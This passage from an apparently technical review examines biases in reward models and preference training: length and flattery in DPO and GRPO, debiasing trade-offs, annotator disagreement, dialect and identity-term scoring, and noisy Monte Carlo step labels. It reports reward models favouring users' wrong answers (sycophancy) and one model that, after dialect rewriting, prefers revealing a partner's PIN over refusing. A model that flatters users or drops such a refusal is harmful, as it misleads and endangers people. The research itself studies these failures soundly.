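| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results are striking because the implicit models dropped almost to chance when the same kind of problem was presented in a different form. The chat results are weaker support. Explicit models did better on the rewritten answers, but their accuracy fell by 8.7 points after the rewriting, while the implicit models' fell by only 4.4. Razin and colleagues argue that new answers from the same dataset also use different words from the training answers, which would explain why the implicit models started ten points behind. That is plausible, but it means the chat experiment can't separate sensitivity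 to wording from lower accuracy in general. Implicit models did clearly better than explicit ones when both were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code.

Razin and colleagues tested whether implicit models do worse than explicit ones because they add up scores for unfinished text, which can be misleading. They trained explicit models on the representation at every token and found that scoring unfinished text didn't account for the gap.

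If annotators share a liking for flattery, this mechanism suggests that DPO would mostly reward the flattering phrases in its training data, such as "Great question!" An explicit reward model might learn to reward flattery in general, including phrases that no annotator compared. DPO's bias would be narrower and perhaps easier to remove. This is only a prediction, because Razin and colleagues explained the effect through tokens but measured only the ranking of whole answers.

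### Length

When annotators share a preference for long answers, dividing the reward equally among tokens rewards filler too. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time, each longer answer has twenty parts, and winners and losers have total scores of 1 and −1. A phrase like "it is also worth noting" that occurs only in the longer answers gets 0.05 when they win and −0.05 when they lose. Its average score is 0.01, whereas it would be zero if annotators had no preference for length.

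Equal division can even create a length bias when the rewards contain none. The clearest case is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that became popular for training models to reason. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

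Every token in an answer gets the same value $A_i$, and the original version of GRPO then divides that value by the number of tokens in the answer. If two of four answers are correct with a reward of 1 and two are wrong with a reward of 0, $A_i$ is 1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | +0.01 |
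| Correct, long | 400 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | 400 | −0.0025 |

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL in Name Only?* that this favours short answers when the model is right and long answers when it is wrong. They trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, the wrong answers got shorter at first and then much longer. In a model that learned only from its own correct answers, correct and wrong answers stayed about equally long.

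The formula determines the push on each token, but the experiment doesn't prove that this push caused the longer answers. Correct answers also became slightly longer under GRPO, which is the opposite of what the division by length predicts. Leaving out the wrong answers also changes more than the incentive for length. A cleaner test would remove only the division by length. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes it, but also removes the division by the standard deviation. A program, not annotators, checked the puzzles. If the rewards came from a model trained on annotators' preferences, any bias they had about length would be a further influence.

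Random label flips weaken a preference for longer answers, while flips that depend on length can reverse it. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons. If a random 10% of labels flip, it still wins 58%. If the flipped 10% are all comparisons that the longer answer had won, it wins only 50%, and the data no longer show a preference for length. With more such flips, the shorter answer would win most comparisons.

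*Learning Where It Matters* repeated its random-flip test with flips that create a "shorter is better" bias. The table shows how often the trained model ranked whole answers correctly. GAPO, the paper's proposed method, shifts the model's parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the average margin of a batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall the most.

| Labels flipped according to length | DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
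|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

With 40% of labels flipped at random, all three methods still ranked 57% to 60% of pairs correctly. When the flips depended on length, Dr.DPO did worse than guessing at flip rates of 20% and above, although it was designed for noisy labels. Its weighting of pairs helps when wrong labels look out of place, but labels that all err toward short answers are consistent with each other, so a model can fit them easily. GAPO did best, though it had lost its lead over DPO by 40%. Part of its advantage may come from its score, which averages over an answer's tokens, whereas DPO's sums over them.

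### Can developers remove a shared bias?

Developers can reduce some shared biases, but the correction often goes too far or brings out a different bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded correct one of about 477. An older reward model favoured padding. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and these models penalized padding, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. The reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

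Fein and colleagues tried a cheap repair that needs no retraining. They averaged the model's internal representations of answers with a feature, such as padding, and subtracted the average for answers without it. This gives a direction *p* (scaled to length 1), which they then removed from every representation *h*:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This worked fairly well for length. When each reward model had 64 answers per prompt to choose from, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The repair also reduced the penalty for expressing doubt.

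Sycophancy proved harder to remove. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model got right on its own, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement didn't solve this, because it either made the models less likely to favor agreement with users who were right or caused other problems. Reward models should favor agreement in some cases, so there may be no single direction that represents only agreement with users who are wrong.

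Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing one bias can shift training pressure onto another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO and a strong reward model, and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the highest penalty, 0.08 per token, with results averaged over four runs each.

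| Measure | No length penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called this a success. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy did not change during training, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

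The penalty is the same for every token, so it doesn't distinguish padding from a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. The model's answers become shorter but overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as pressure moving from length to confidence. The effect could also be more direct, if short answers leave out the doubts and background facts that had helped the model answer correctly.

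They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out this kind of trade, even when the true quality of every answer is known. The proof uses four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test results, and differ only in the language model that training starts from. The correction succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, swaps one bias for another in a third, and overcorrects in the last. Developers therefore have to examine what the model writes after training and measure features other than the one they corrected. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind.

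Their retest of an earlier length correction shows how a fixed measure can mislead. Across all prompts, the correction lowered the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But the comparison that matters in training is between answers to the same prompt. Within individual prompts, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

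Another approach is to change the data. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) divide the features of an answer into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it. In their simplified model of DPO, a spurious feature gains credit either because it is more common in winning answers or because it varies with a core feature and receives some of that feature's credit. Both depend on how the data was produced, so collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

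Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of answers that differ only in spurious features, with a coin toss deciding which one counts as the winner. If the model gives a tie a margin of *m*, the average push from training on it is proportional to

$$\tanh(m/2)$$

multiplied by the difference in the spurious features. A tie with a margin of zero has no effect, since the model already treats the two answers as equal, while a tie with a margin of 3 pushes about twice as hard as one with a margin of 1. Moya and colleagues therefore keep the ties with the largest margins, positive or negative. Finding them only requires running the model, without any extra training.

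They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age correlated with quality in the training data. In the other, safe answers usually contained more of a certain emoji. The test data reversed both patterns. With 500 ties chosen by margin, accuracy was 92.1% for hotels and 68.4% for emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 ties chosen at random.

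These gains are large, but the researchers had planted the irrelevant features themselves and knew exactly how to change them. With ordinary preference data, someone has to decide that a feature shouldn't count, then rewrite answers to change only that feature. Like the repairs above, the method corrects the scores of whole answers, and Moya and colleagues didn't measure which tokens lost the credit.

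Ties also don't suit the example of accuracy and layout, because annotators do care about layout there. Training on ties between tidy and messy answers would teach the model to ignore it. Correcting for an average flip rate doesn't help either. At 25%, the correction doubles both weights, to 0.4 for accuracy and 1.6 for layout, so layout still gets four times the credit. Using separate flip rates, 40% for accuracy and 10% for layout, returns both weights to 1, but the developer has to find out how often annotators err about each quality, for instance by having experts recheck a sample of each kind of pair. It may be simpler to make accuracy easier to judge. If a reference answer lowered annotators' flip rate on accuracy from 40% to 20%, the weight on accuracy would rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

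## What happens to the judgments and language of minority groups?

Most annotators share the biases in the last section. A minority group can face two other problems, which need separate tests. Its members may judge answers differently from other annotators, and the scores may then give their judgments too little weight. A reward model may also score their language inaccurately if they write differently, whoever labelled the data. A developer could recruit a perfectly representative set of annotators and still get a reward model that scores a dialect inaccurately, if few of the answers they compared were in that dialect.

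### A minority that looks like noise

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answers that open with a joke, 20% prefer answers that don't, and nobody makes mistakes. If a win for the joke counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the joke's weight is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Now suppose every annotator prefers the joke, but a random 20% of labels are mistakes. The weight is 1 − 2 × 0.2, which is also 0.6. The Bradley-Terry margin is also the same, 1.39, so any method that divides it among tokens gives the joke's words the same scores in both cases.

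The right correction still depends on where the 20% come from. If they are slips, the true weight is 1, but if they are from people who dislike jokes, 0.6 is already the correct average. A debiased loss like rDPO gives a weight of 1 either way, so it removes the minority's preference if there is a minority. Majority voting also reduces the minority's influence, even without a debiased loss. If a developer keeps only the majority label of three annotators, the joke wins 90% of pairs and its weight rises to 0.79. With five annotators, the weight is 0.88.

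*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that collecting more anonymous labels doesn't help tell the explanations for disagreement apart. The paper adds a third explanation, that some people have no preference and pick at random because the form requires a choice. All three explanations in the table produce an 80–20 split.

| What lies behind the 80% | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | People who would say "no preference" |
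|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone likes the joke, and 20% of labels are slips | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| 80% like it and 20% dislike it | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% like it and 40% don't care | 32% | 20% | 40% |

Asking the same people again separates the cases. For each person, take the average of their answers over many repetitions, from +1 (always picks the joke) to −1 (never does). Let τ be the variance of this average across people. Saravanan and colleagues show that

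$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where the two *D*s are the rates of disagreement in the second and third columns. For the three rows, τ is 0, 0.64 and 0.24. The test can be cheap. If ten people all repeat their earlier answers, slips at a rate of 20% are an unlikely explanation, since they would produce that result only 2% of the time. But the formula assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's views. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to have a more settled view than they do.

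Real annotators probably fall between the first two rows. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the same rate held for the joke, the gap would be seven points (32% − 25%), and only about a fifth of the disagreement would come from stable differences between people.

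Knowing who gave each label also helps distinguish mistakes from real dislike, even if nobody judges the same pair twice. If the 20% are mistakes, each annotator should reject the joke in about 4 of 20 different pairs. If they come from people who consistently dislike the joke, one annotator in five will reject it every time and the rest never will. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about annotators, no method that fits a model by minimizing an average loss can reliably estimate how much their preferences vary, however much data it has. Most preference training uses such methods.

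This helps explain why practitioners couldn't tell minority opinions from noise in a study cited by *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), a review of how researchers handle disagreement. Nobody could make that distinction from one anonymous label per pair. A common form of quality control makes the problem worse by dropping annotators who often disagree with the majority, which in the joke example would remove exactly the 20%. Fleisig and colleagues recommend the safer check of including a few items on which nobody could reasonably disagree and dropping the annotators who get those wrong.

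None of this recovers the views of people the developer never asked. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing site, are younger and more often white than the US population. If people who dislike jokes make up 20% of users but only 5% of annotators, the weight is 0.9 before any correction.

### Minorities of opinion and demographic groups

The 20% need not belong to one demographic group. In a hate speech study that Fleisig and colleagues describe, people's use of social media and their views on whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal in predicting how they labelled posts. Race also helped, but gender and education did not. *Beyond Consensus* also cites evidence that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does.

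Demographics also matter more in some datasets than in others, and the level of agreement does not reliably predict how much they matter. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares a toxicity dataset and a safety dataset with similarly low agreement (alphas of 0.27 and 0.24). Demographics, especially age, were strongly related to the ratings in the toxicity dataset but only weakly related to those in the safety dataset, even though the safety dataset had 123 labels per item.

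Suppose a group makes up a quarter of annotators, and 35% of its members dislike the joke, compared with 15% of everyone else. Overall, 20% of annotators still dislike it. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, the joke gets a weight of 0.3 in this group's model and 0.7 in the other. The weights reflect a real difference between the groups, but both models still favour the joke, and 56% of the people who dislike it are outside the group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) similarly argues that comparing insiders with outsiders misses the variety of views within each identity group about reclaimed language, such as slurs that members of the targeted group now use themselves.

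### Do groups point to different words?

People can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so a group could agree with everyone else about which answer is better, yet the token scores could still reward words that didn't drive its choice. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) looked for such differences in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* They recruited 744 Black, Latino and White annotators and split each of the three groups into people under 36 and people over 37. One person from each of the six resulting groups labelled each text and marked the words that supported the label. Annotators labelled customer reviews and sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and chose answers to multiple-choice common-sense questions.

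To separate annotators' reasons from their labels, the researchers compared the marked words only where all six people had given the same label. That left 209 of 480 customer reviews, 152 of 263 film sentences and 161 of 500 common-sense questions. On average, White annotators' marks matched other people's more closely than minority annotators' marks did. Young Black annotators' marks matched other people's least, especially on the customer reviews and film sentences.

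Because each text had only one annotator from each group, the study couldn't measure how well two young Black annotators agree. Their marks might differ from other people's because the group has its own way of reading reviews, or because its members also differ among themselves. Only the first would be a reason to train on the group's marks separately.

Jakobsen and colleagues also trained 16 models of that period, such as BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers for the same tasks and estimated which words the classifiers relied on. These words generally matched those of older and White annotators best. On the reviews, they matched the older half of each ethnic group better than the younger half, except among White annotators of film sentences. On the common-sense questions, the match differed little between groups.

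This evidence is weaker than it seems. With one of the two methods for finding the classifiers' words, those words matched the ones people marked with an average F1 of 0.29. People marked about 30% of the words, and the researchers selected the same share for each classifier. Picking 30% at random would give an F1 of about 0.30, so the classifiers' words were no closer to people's than chance. With the same method, the F1 gap between the best- and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054, but part of that gap could arise because a group that marks more words gets a higher score by chance.

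Newer models also match some groups better than others. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) reused the film sentences and common-sense questions with GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Medium. They asked each model for a label and a list of the words that supported it. The labels matched those of older annotators much better than those of younger ones, especially among Black and White annotators. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group, such as a 25-year-old Caucasian man, didn't bring its answers closer to those of the real group. In a separate test on hate speech, different personas mostly picked the same words. Simulated annotators are therefore a poor substitute for a group that is missing from the data.

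In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the possible answers to questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared them with the answers of 60 groups. The models ranked the groups similarly by how closely they matched, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were people from the South and people with less formal education. The ranking of income groups was nearly the same in every model (0.91), but the ranking of ethnic groups varied much more (0.30), so these results don't show a consistent ethnic bias. They also don't show that any group's preference labels caused the match, because the models may have picked up these opinions from ordinary text before training on preferences.

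### How reward models score dialect

A group's judgments and its language are harder to separate when annotators interpret a dialect they don't speak. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) asked people to label the emotions in tweets written in African American English. Community members and outsiders labelled several emotions differently. On tweets with profanity, they differed on sadness, disgust and love. If outsiders misread a tweet, adding more of their labels will make the mistake look more certain.

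*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on African American English, using pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. The researchers took 1,843 pairs from RewardBench and used a program to translate the prompts and answers into the dialect. All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

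This is the most relevant result for training, because it concerns which of two answers gets the higher score. But the program changed the text by rule, and speakers of the dialect had rated text from one of its two parts only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Some of the drop may come from unnatural sentences rather than dialect. The researchers also assumed that the better answer stays better after translation, so the test doesn't measure which answers speakers of the dialect would prefer.

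When Mire and colleagues compared the scores of matched texts, all 17 models favoured mainstream English over the program's translations into the dialect. On 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers, mostly tweets, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured the dialect and two showed no significant difference. The nine included all three models with "DPO" in their names, whose scores are sums of token scores. Neither comparison is ideal, because the first relied on machine translations and the human-written texts in the second had no prompts.

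The models also preferred replies in mainstream English to prompts in African American English, which Mire and colleagues describe as steering the conversation toward mainstream English. The preference was about as strong when the prompt was in mainstream English, so the models seem to favour mainstream replies whatever the user writes. It is also unclear what the models should do instead, because Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

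They think the accuracy may drop partly because the dialect is rare in preference data. That would also make the scores of its words noisier, as with any rare wording.

### Gaps that change with the topic

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, changed only the dialect of the question. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to each of 1,200 reasoning problems, first with the question in standard American English and then with it in African American English. The table gives the average difference in score. Positive numbers mean the answer scored higher with the standard version.

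| Kind of problem | Standard minus dialect |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

A test with equal numbers of each kind of question would find an average gap of only 0.06 and hide the much larger gap for algorithms. The gap also depended on the model. One reward model built on a base version of Llama favoured the standard question by 0.41, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured the dialect by 0.19. All the differences by topic were small compared with the normal spread of scores.

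Even a consistent gap of this kind may have no effect on training. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that the Bradley-Terry loss and GRPO both compare only answers to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts have no common scale. If two answers score 2.0 and 1.0 when the question is in standard English, and 1.57 and 0.57 when it is in dialect, the difference between the answers is 1.0 in both cases, so the gap of 0.43 cancels.

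A gap in scores between demographic groups matters if it changes which answers score higher than others. Demir and colleagues found that one reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. This advantage would cancel if it were the same for every answer, but it was larger for answers that a model had written for those prompts, and the extra part doesn't cancel. They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved answers overall while widening the differences in quality between demographic groups. To test for such differences, they swapped the demographic words in one set of answers and scored both sets under the same prompt, so any remaining gap must come from the answers.

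### Why a word list can't detect the bias

Elle checked for dialect bias in an apparently simple way, by scoring dialect and standard English words one at a time. The tokens appeared in only one version of matched texts, such as "wanna" and "lil" for the dialects and "Calculate" and "regardless" for standard English. Each token served as the whole answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts scored 0.55 higher on average. They scored higher for four of the five dialects, while Indian English showed no clear difference in raw scores.

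The same ten reward models gave answers lower scores when an algorithm question was in African American English, even though they appear to favour dialect in that list. The results are compatible because one test changed the question and the other changed the answer, but they show that a word's score in isolation is a poor guide to its effect in a full text. A reward model scores the whole text at once, so "wanna" could raise the score of a friendly reply and lower that of a technical one.

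The words on the two lists also differ in ways other than dialect. "Calculate" is a strange answer in any dialect to a question about the greatest thing ever. And much of a dialect is grammar, which word lists can't capture. In one of Mire and colleagues' examples, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The second version contains no words specific to the dialect, but after the translation, one reward model switched from preferring a refusal to preferring an answer that gave out the PIN.

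An audit therefore needs matched passages on several topics, and it needs to hold the prompt fixed when comparing answers. Token scores could still be useful if calculated within those passages. DPO scores and the prefix rule both depend on the preceding text, so they could show where in a sentence the scores of two versions begin to differ.

### Names of groups

The names of minority groups can also get low scores, even when annotators have nothing against the groups. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000, as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. One model's lowest-scoring tokens included "blacks" alongside "murderers". Another's included "homosexuals" among fragments of computer code.

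They then compared the models with EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. "Black people" came about 203rd out of roughly 7,500 entries (people, things and ideas) in the human ranking, and 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. The site's 12,515 users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, but a difference of more than 6,000 places is too large to attribute to the website alone.

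Christian and colleagues suggest that the cause is training against harmful content. Suppose an annotator correctly prefers a polite refusal that doesn't mention a minority group to an answer that insults the group by name. The name is then part of the rejected answer, and if that answer's score is split equally among its parts, the name gets the same negative score as the insult. If the name appears in 90 rejected answers and 30 chosen ones, and each answer has ten parts and a total score of −1 if rejected or 1 if chosen, the name's average score is −0.05. The result would be the same even if members of the group had labelled every pair.

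The researchers couldn't test this explanation because the training data was poorly documented, but another of their results fits it. When they searched for the short answers that one small model scored lowest, "Jews" appeared in the results for questions about both the greatest and the worst thing ever. A low score is desirable for the second question, but low scores for both suggest that the model penalizes any mention of the group rather than ranking the group as bad.

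These are isolated words too, so they have the same weakness as the dialect list. A model that gives "Black people" a low score as a two-word answer may not give a low score to a medical answer that mentions Black patients. Christian and colleagues also found that common words tend to score higher than rare ones, whatever they mean.

### From a group's labels to token scores

None of these studies follows a group's preference labels through training to the scores of particular tokens. Jakobsen and colleagues compared groups' reasons with classifiers trained on other people's labels. The studies of dialect and identity terms tested finished reward models without information on who had labelled the models' training data.

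To test this directly, researchers could train one reward model on all the labels and another without the group's labels, then divide both models' scores among tokens by the same rule. They would also need a third model, trained without an equally large random set of labels, because token scores change somewhat whenever the data change. If the group consists of exactly the 20% who dislike jokes, leaving it out should raise the joke's weight from 0.6 to 1. If it is the more mixed group, in which 35% dislike jokes, the weight should rise only to 0.7.

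Comparing groups requires a dataset that records who made each choice. PRISM, which Elle used in the study of opinions, has human feedback on 27,172 conversations and records nine characteristics of the people who gave the feedback, including race, age and religion. But its participants judged replies in their own conversations, so a difference between groups could also come from what they asked about.

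## How much error is added when steps are labelled from final answers?

In mathematics, a program can compare a solution's final answer with the correct one, so nobody has to choose between two responses. But the result applies to the whole solution, so developers who want a score for each line of reasoning have to infer those scores from it. Ding, Shi and colleagues found in *SCAN* (2025) that the usual way of doing this is wrong about where the first mistake is, or whether there is one, in more than half of solutions.

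### Human step labels

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the whole. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the classic case for training process reward models on human labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for competition problems. Annotators labelled each step positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. To take part, annotators had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

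Annotators stop at the first error because a later step can follow correctly from a false one. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out, it is then unclear whether to call the later step correct.

Lightman and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. On 234 questions from recent exams, the process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, and step labels again gave better results. A large reward model supplied the labels in that comparison, so the result is evidence for step labels in general, not specifically for human ones.

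### How sampling produces a step label

Human step labels are expensive, and most developers now use a substitute called Monte Carlo estimation:

1. A model writes a solution, and a program splits it into steps.
2. The developer cuts the solution off after a step and has a model finish it *N* times, often 8 or 16.
3. A program counts how many of these continuations reach the correct final answer. Call this number *K*.
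4. The developer turns *K* into a label. The common "hard" rule calls the step good if *K* is at least 1. A "soft" label is the fraction *K/N*.

Sampling eight continuations per step takes 80 continuations for a ten-step solution. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM, a method that labels steps from final answers, reduces this work with a binary search for the first error. If any continuation from the middle of the solution reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the later half, and otherwise to the earlier half. Ten steps then need at most four checks, but one misleading check sends the search to the wrong half.

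If each continuation has a chance *r* of succeeding, the hard rule marks the step as good with probability

$$P(\text{good}) = 1-(1-r)^N$$

Suppose a step is wrong, but the model corrects the error and reaches the right answer in 10% of continuations. With eight continuations, the rule marks the step as good with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Now suppose a step is right, but the problem is so hard that only 10% of continuations succeed. The rule marks this step as bad with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Both steps have the same chance of being marked good because the formula depends on *r*, the fraction of continuations that succeed, and not on whether the step is correct.

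Sampling more continuations makes the rule less likely to mark the right step as bad but more likely to mark the wrong step as good. With 32, these error rates are 3% and 97%. With enough continuations, the rule would mark as good every step from which the model could ever reach the answer.

Whether more right steps are labelled wrong or more wrong steps are labelled right depends on how hard the problem is for the sampling model. For example, an easy problem and a hard problem might each have 80 right steps and 20 wrong ones, with eight continuations sampled from each step. On the easy problem, 80% of continuations from right steps and 10% from wrong steps reach the correct final answer. On the hard problem, the rates are 10% and 1%.

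| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps marked as bad | 0 of 80 | 34 of 80 |
| Wrong steps marked as good | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

A stronger sampling model won't eliminate these errors by itself. It makes hard problems easy, which removes most of the errors in the first row but adds to those in the second. If the model recovers from a wrong step half the time, the rule approves that step 99.6% of the time.

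### Correct steps and promising steps

Whether these labels are errors depends on their purpose. Some researchers want a process reward model to judge whether a step is correct, while others want it to predict whether the solution will reach the right answer. A low score for a correct step on a very hard problem is a mistake for the first purpose but a good prediction for the second.

As a forecast, *K/N* is right on average, and its only error comes from random sampling. With eight continuations and a true chance of success of 50%, it is typically off by about 18 percentage points. That error is large if developers reward each step for the change in the forecast, the use that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved to be safe. A step that raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% will appear to lower it about a quarter of the time.

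Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, address this kind of error by training on the count instead of the fraction. Their model predicts a range of plausible success rates for each step, and training adjusts the range so that the observed count, such as 3 out of 16, becomes likely. When the model picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard model trained on *K/N*. Part of the gain may come from the selection method, which also marked down solutions with many uncertain steps. The method can't show whether a step is correct, because even a perfect estimate of the success rate doesn't establish that.

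The direction of the error affects how developers should combine step scores into one score for a solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, argue that soft labels underrate correct steps, because the model may fail later, and that hard labels overrate wrong steps. High scores should therefore be more reliable with soft labels, and low scores with hard labels. In their tests of three models on school mathematics, judging a solution by its highest step score beat using its lowest by 2.3 to 3.5 points with soft labels. With hard labels, using the lowest score was better by 1.1 to 2.2 points.

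### Where the errors fall

Ding and colleagues measured the errors on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. They had four models label the same solutions, using eight continuations per step. Labels that placed the first error too early were mostly on problems the model rarely solved. The stronger Qwen model's late labels were mostly on problems it usually solved, while the Llama model's were spread more evenly.

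On problems a model usually solved, its label often fell slightly after the true error. The formula predicts this pattern. If the chance of recovery stays at 10% after a wrong step, the hard rule marks the right step 43% of the time, one step late 25%, and two steps late 14%.

SCAN tries to reduce labelling errors in two ways. It labels only wrong solutions to problems that the model solves fairly often, because the labels are more reliable there. It also softens the labels just before the supposed error by dividing the success rate of continuations from each step by the model's success rate on the whole problem. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time but only one continuation in eight succeeds after some step, that step gets a label of 0.125/0.8, or about 0.16, instead of the 1 that the hard rule would give it.

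SCAN reduced the share of noisy labels from 56.2% to 19.1% with a Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% with a Qwen model. Much of this reduction probably comes from leaving out hard problems, which avoids errors without correcting them. On easier problems, SCAN also counts every step as correct if the final answer is correct. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that Monte Carlo methods can't catch faulty reasoning that still reaches the correct answer.

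### When the model corrects itself later

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, focus on wrong steps that get good labels because the model later corrects them. They compared hard Monte Carlo labels from seven sampling models with the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. The labels matched on 61% to 67% of steps, with 63% for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. Their accuracy and F1 figures imply that giving every step the same label would have matched the human labels on up to about 59% of steps, so the Monte Carlo labels were only a small improvement on that baseline.

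To fix this, they had a language model check whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step in question, and counted the continuation as a failure if it did. This raised the match with human labels to between 67% and 71%, which still leaves about three steps in ten wrong. One reason may be that a model can also correct a mistake without mentioning it, for instance by recalculating a number.

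They then trained a process reward model on the corrected labels in several rounds. Whenever the model's score for a step differed from the label by more than a set amount, the score replaced the label. In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A model trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final model gave it 35.8. However, this method will also replace correct labels when the model's score is far enough off.

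A third way to clean the labels is to keep only solutions on which Monte Carlo estimation and a language model judge agree about where the error is. When *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) applied this filter to 860,000 solutions, about 40% remained. This smaller dataset worked much better than the full set of Monte Carlo labels and about as well as the judge's labels for all the solutions.

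The table compares models of the same size trained on these kinds of labels. The middle columns cover Omni-MATH, a difficult part of ProcessBench. F1 here is the harmonic mean of those two rates, averaged over all four parts of the benchmark.

| Training labels | First error located | Correct solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd dataset) | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 |
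| Monte Carlo (Xie and colleagues) | 12.9% | 54.6% | 30.4 |
| Xie and colleagues, corrected labels | 20.8% | 55.7% | 44.3 |
| Xie and colleagues, after all rounds | 32.9% | 61.9% | 57.4 |
| SCAN | 37.8% | 53.1% | 59.1 |
| Human (Lightman and colleagues) | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo and judge agree | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5 |

Label errors carry over to the trained models. The Math-Shepherd model accepted almost everything, as expected if many wrong steps were labelled as good. The other Monte Carlo model rejected nearly half of the correct solutions and still located few errors.

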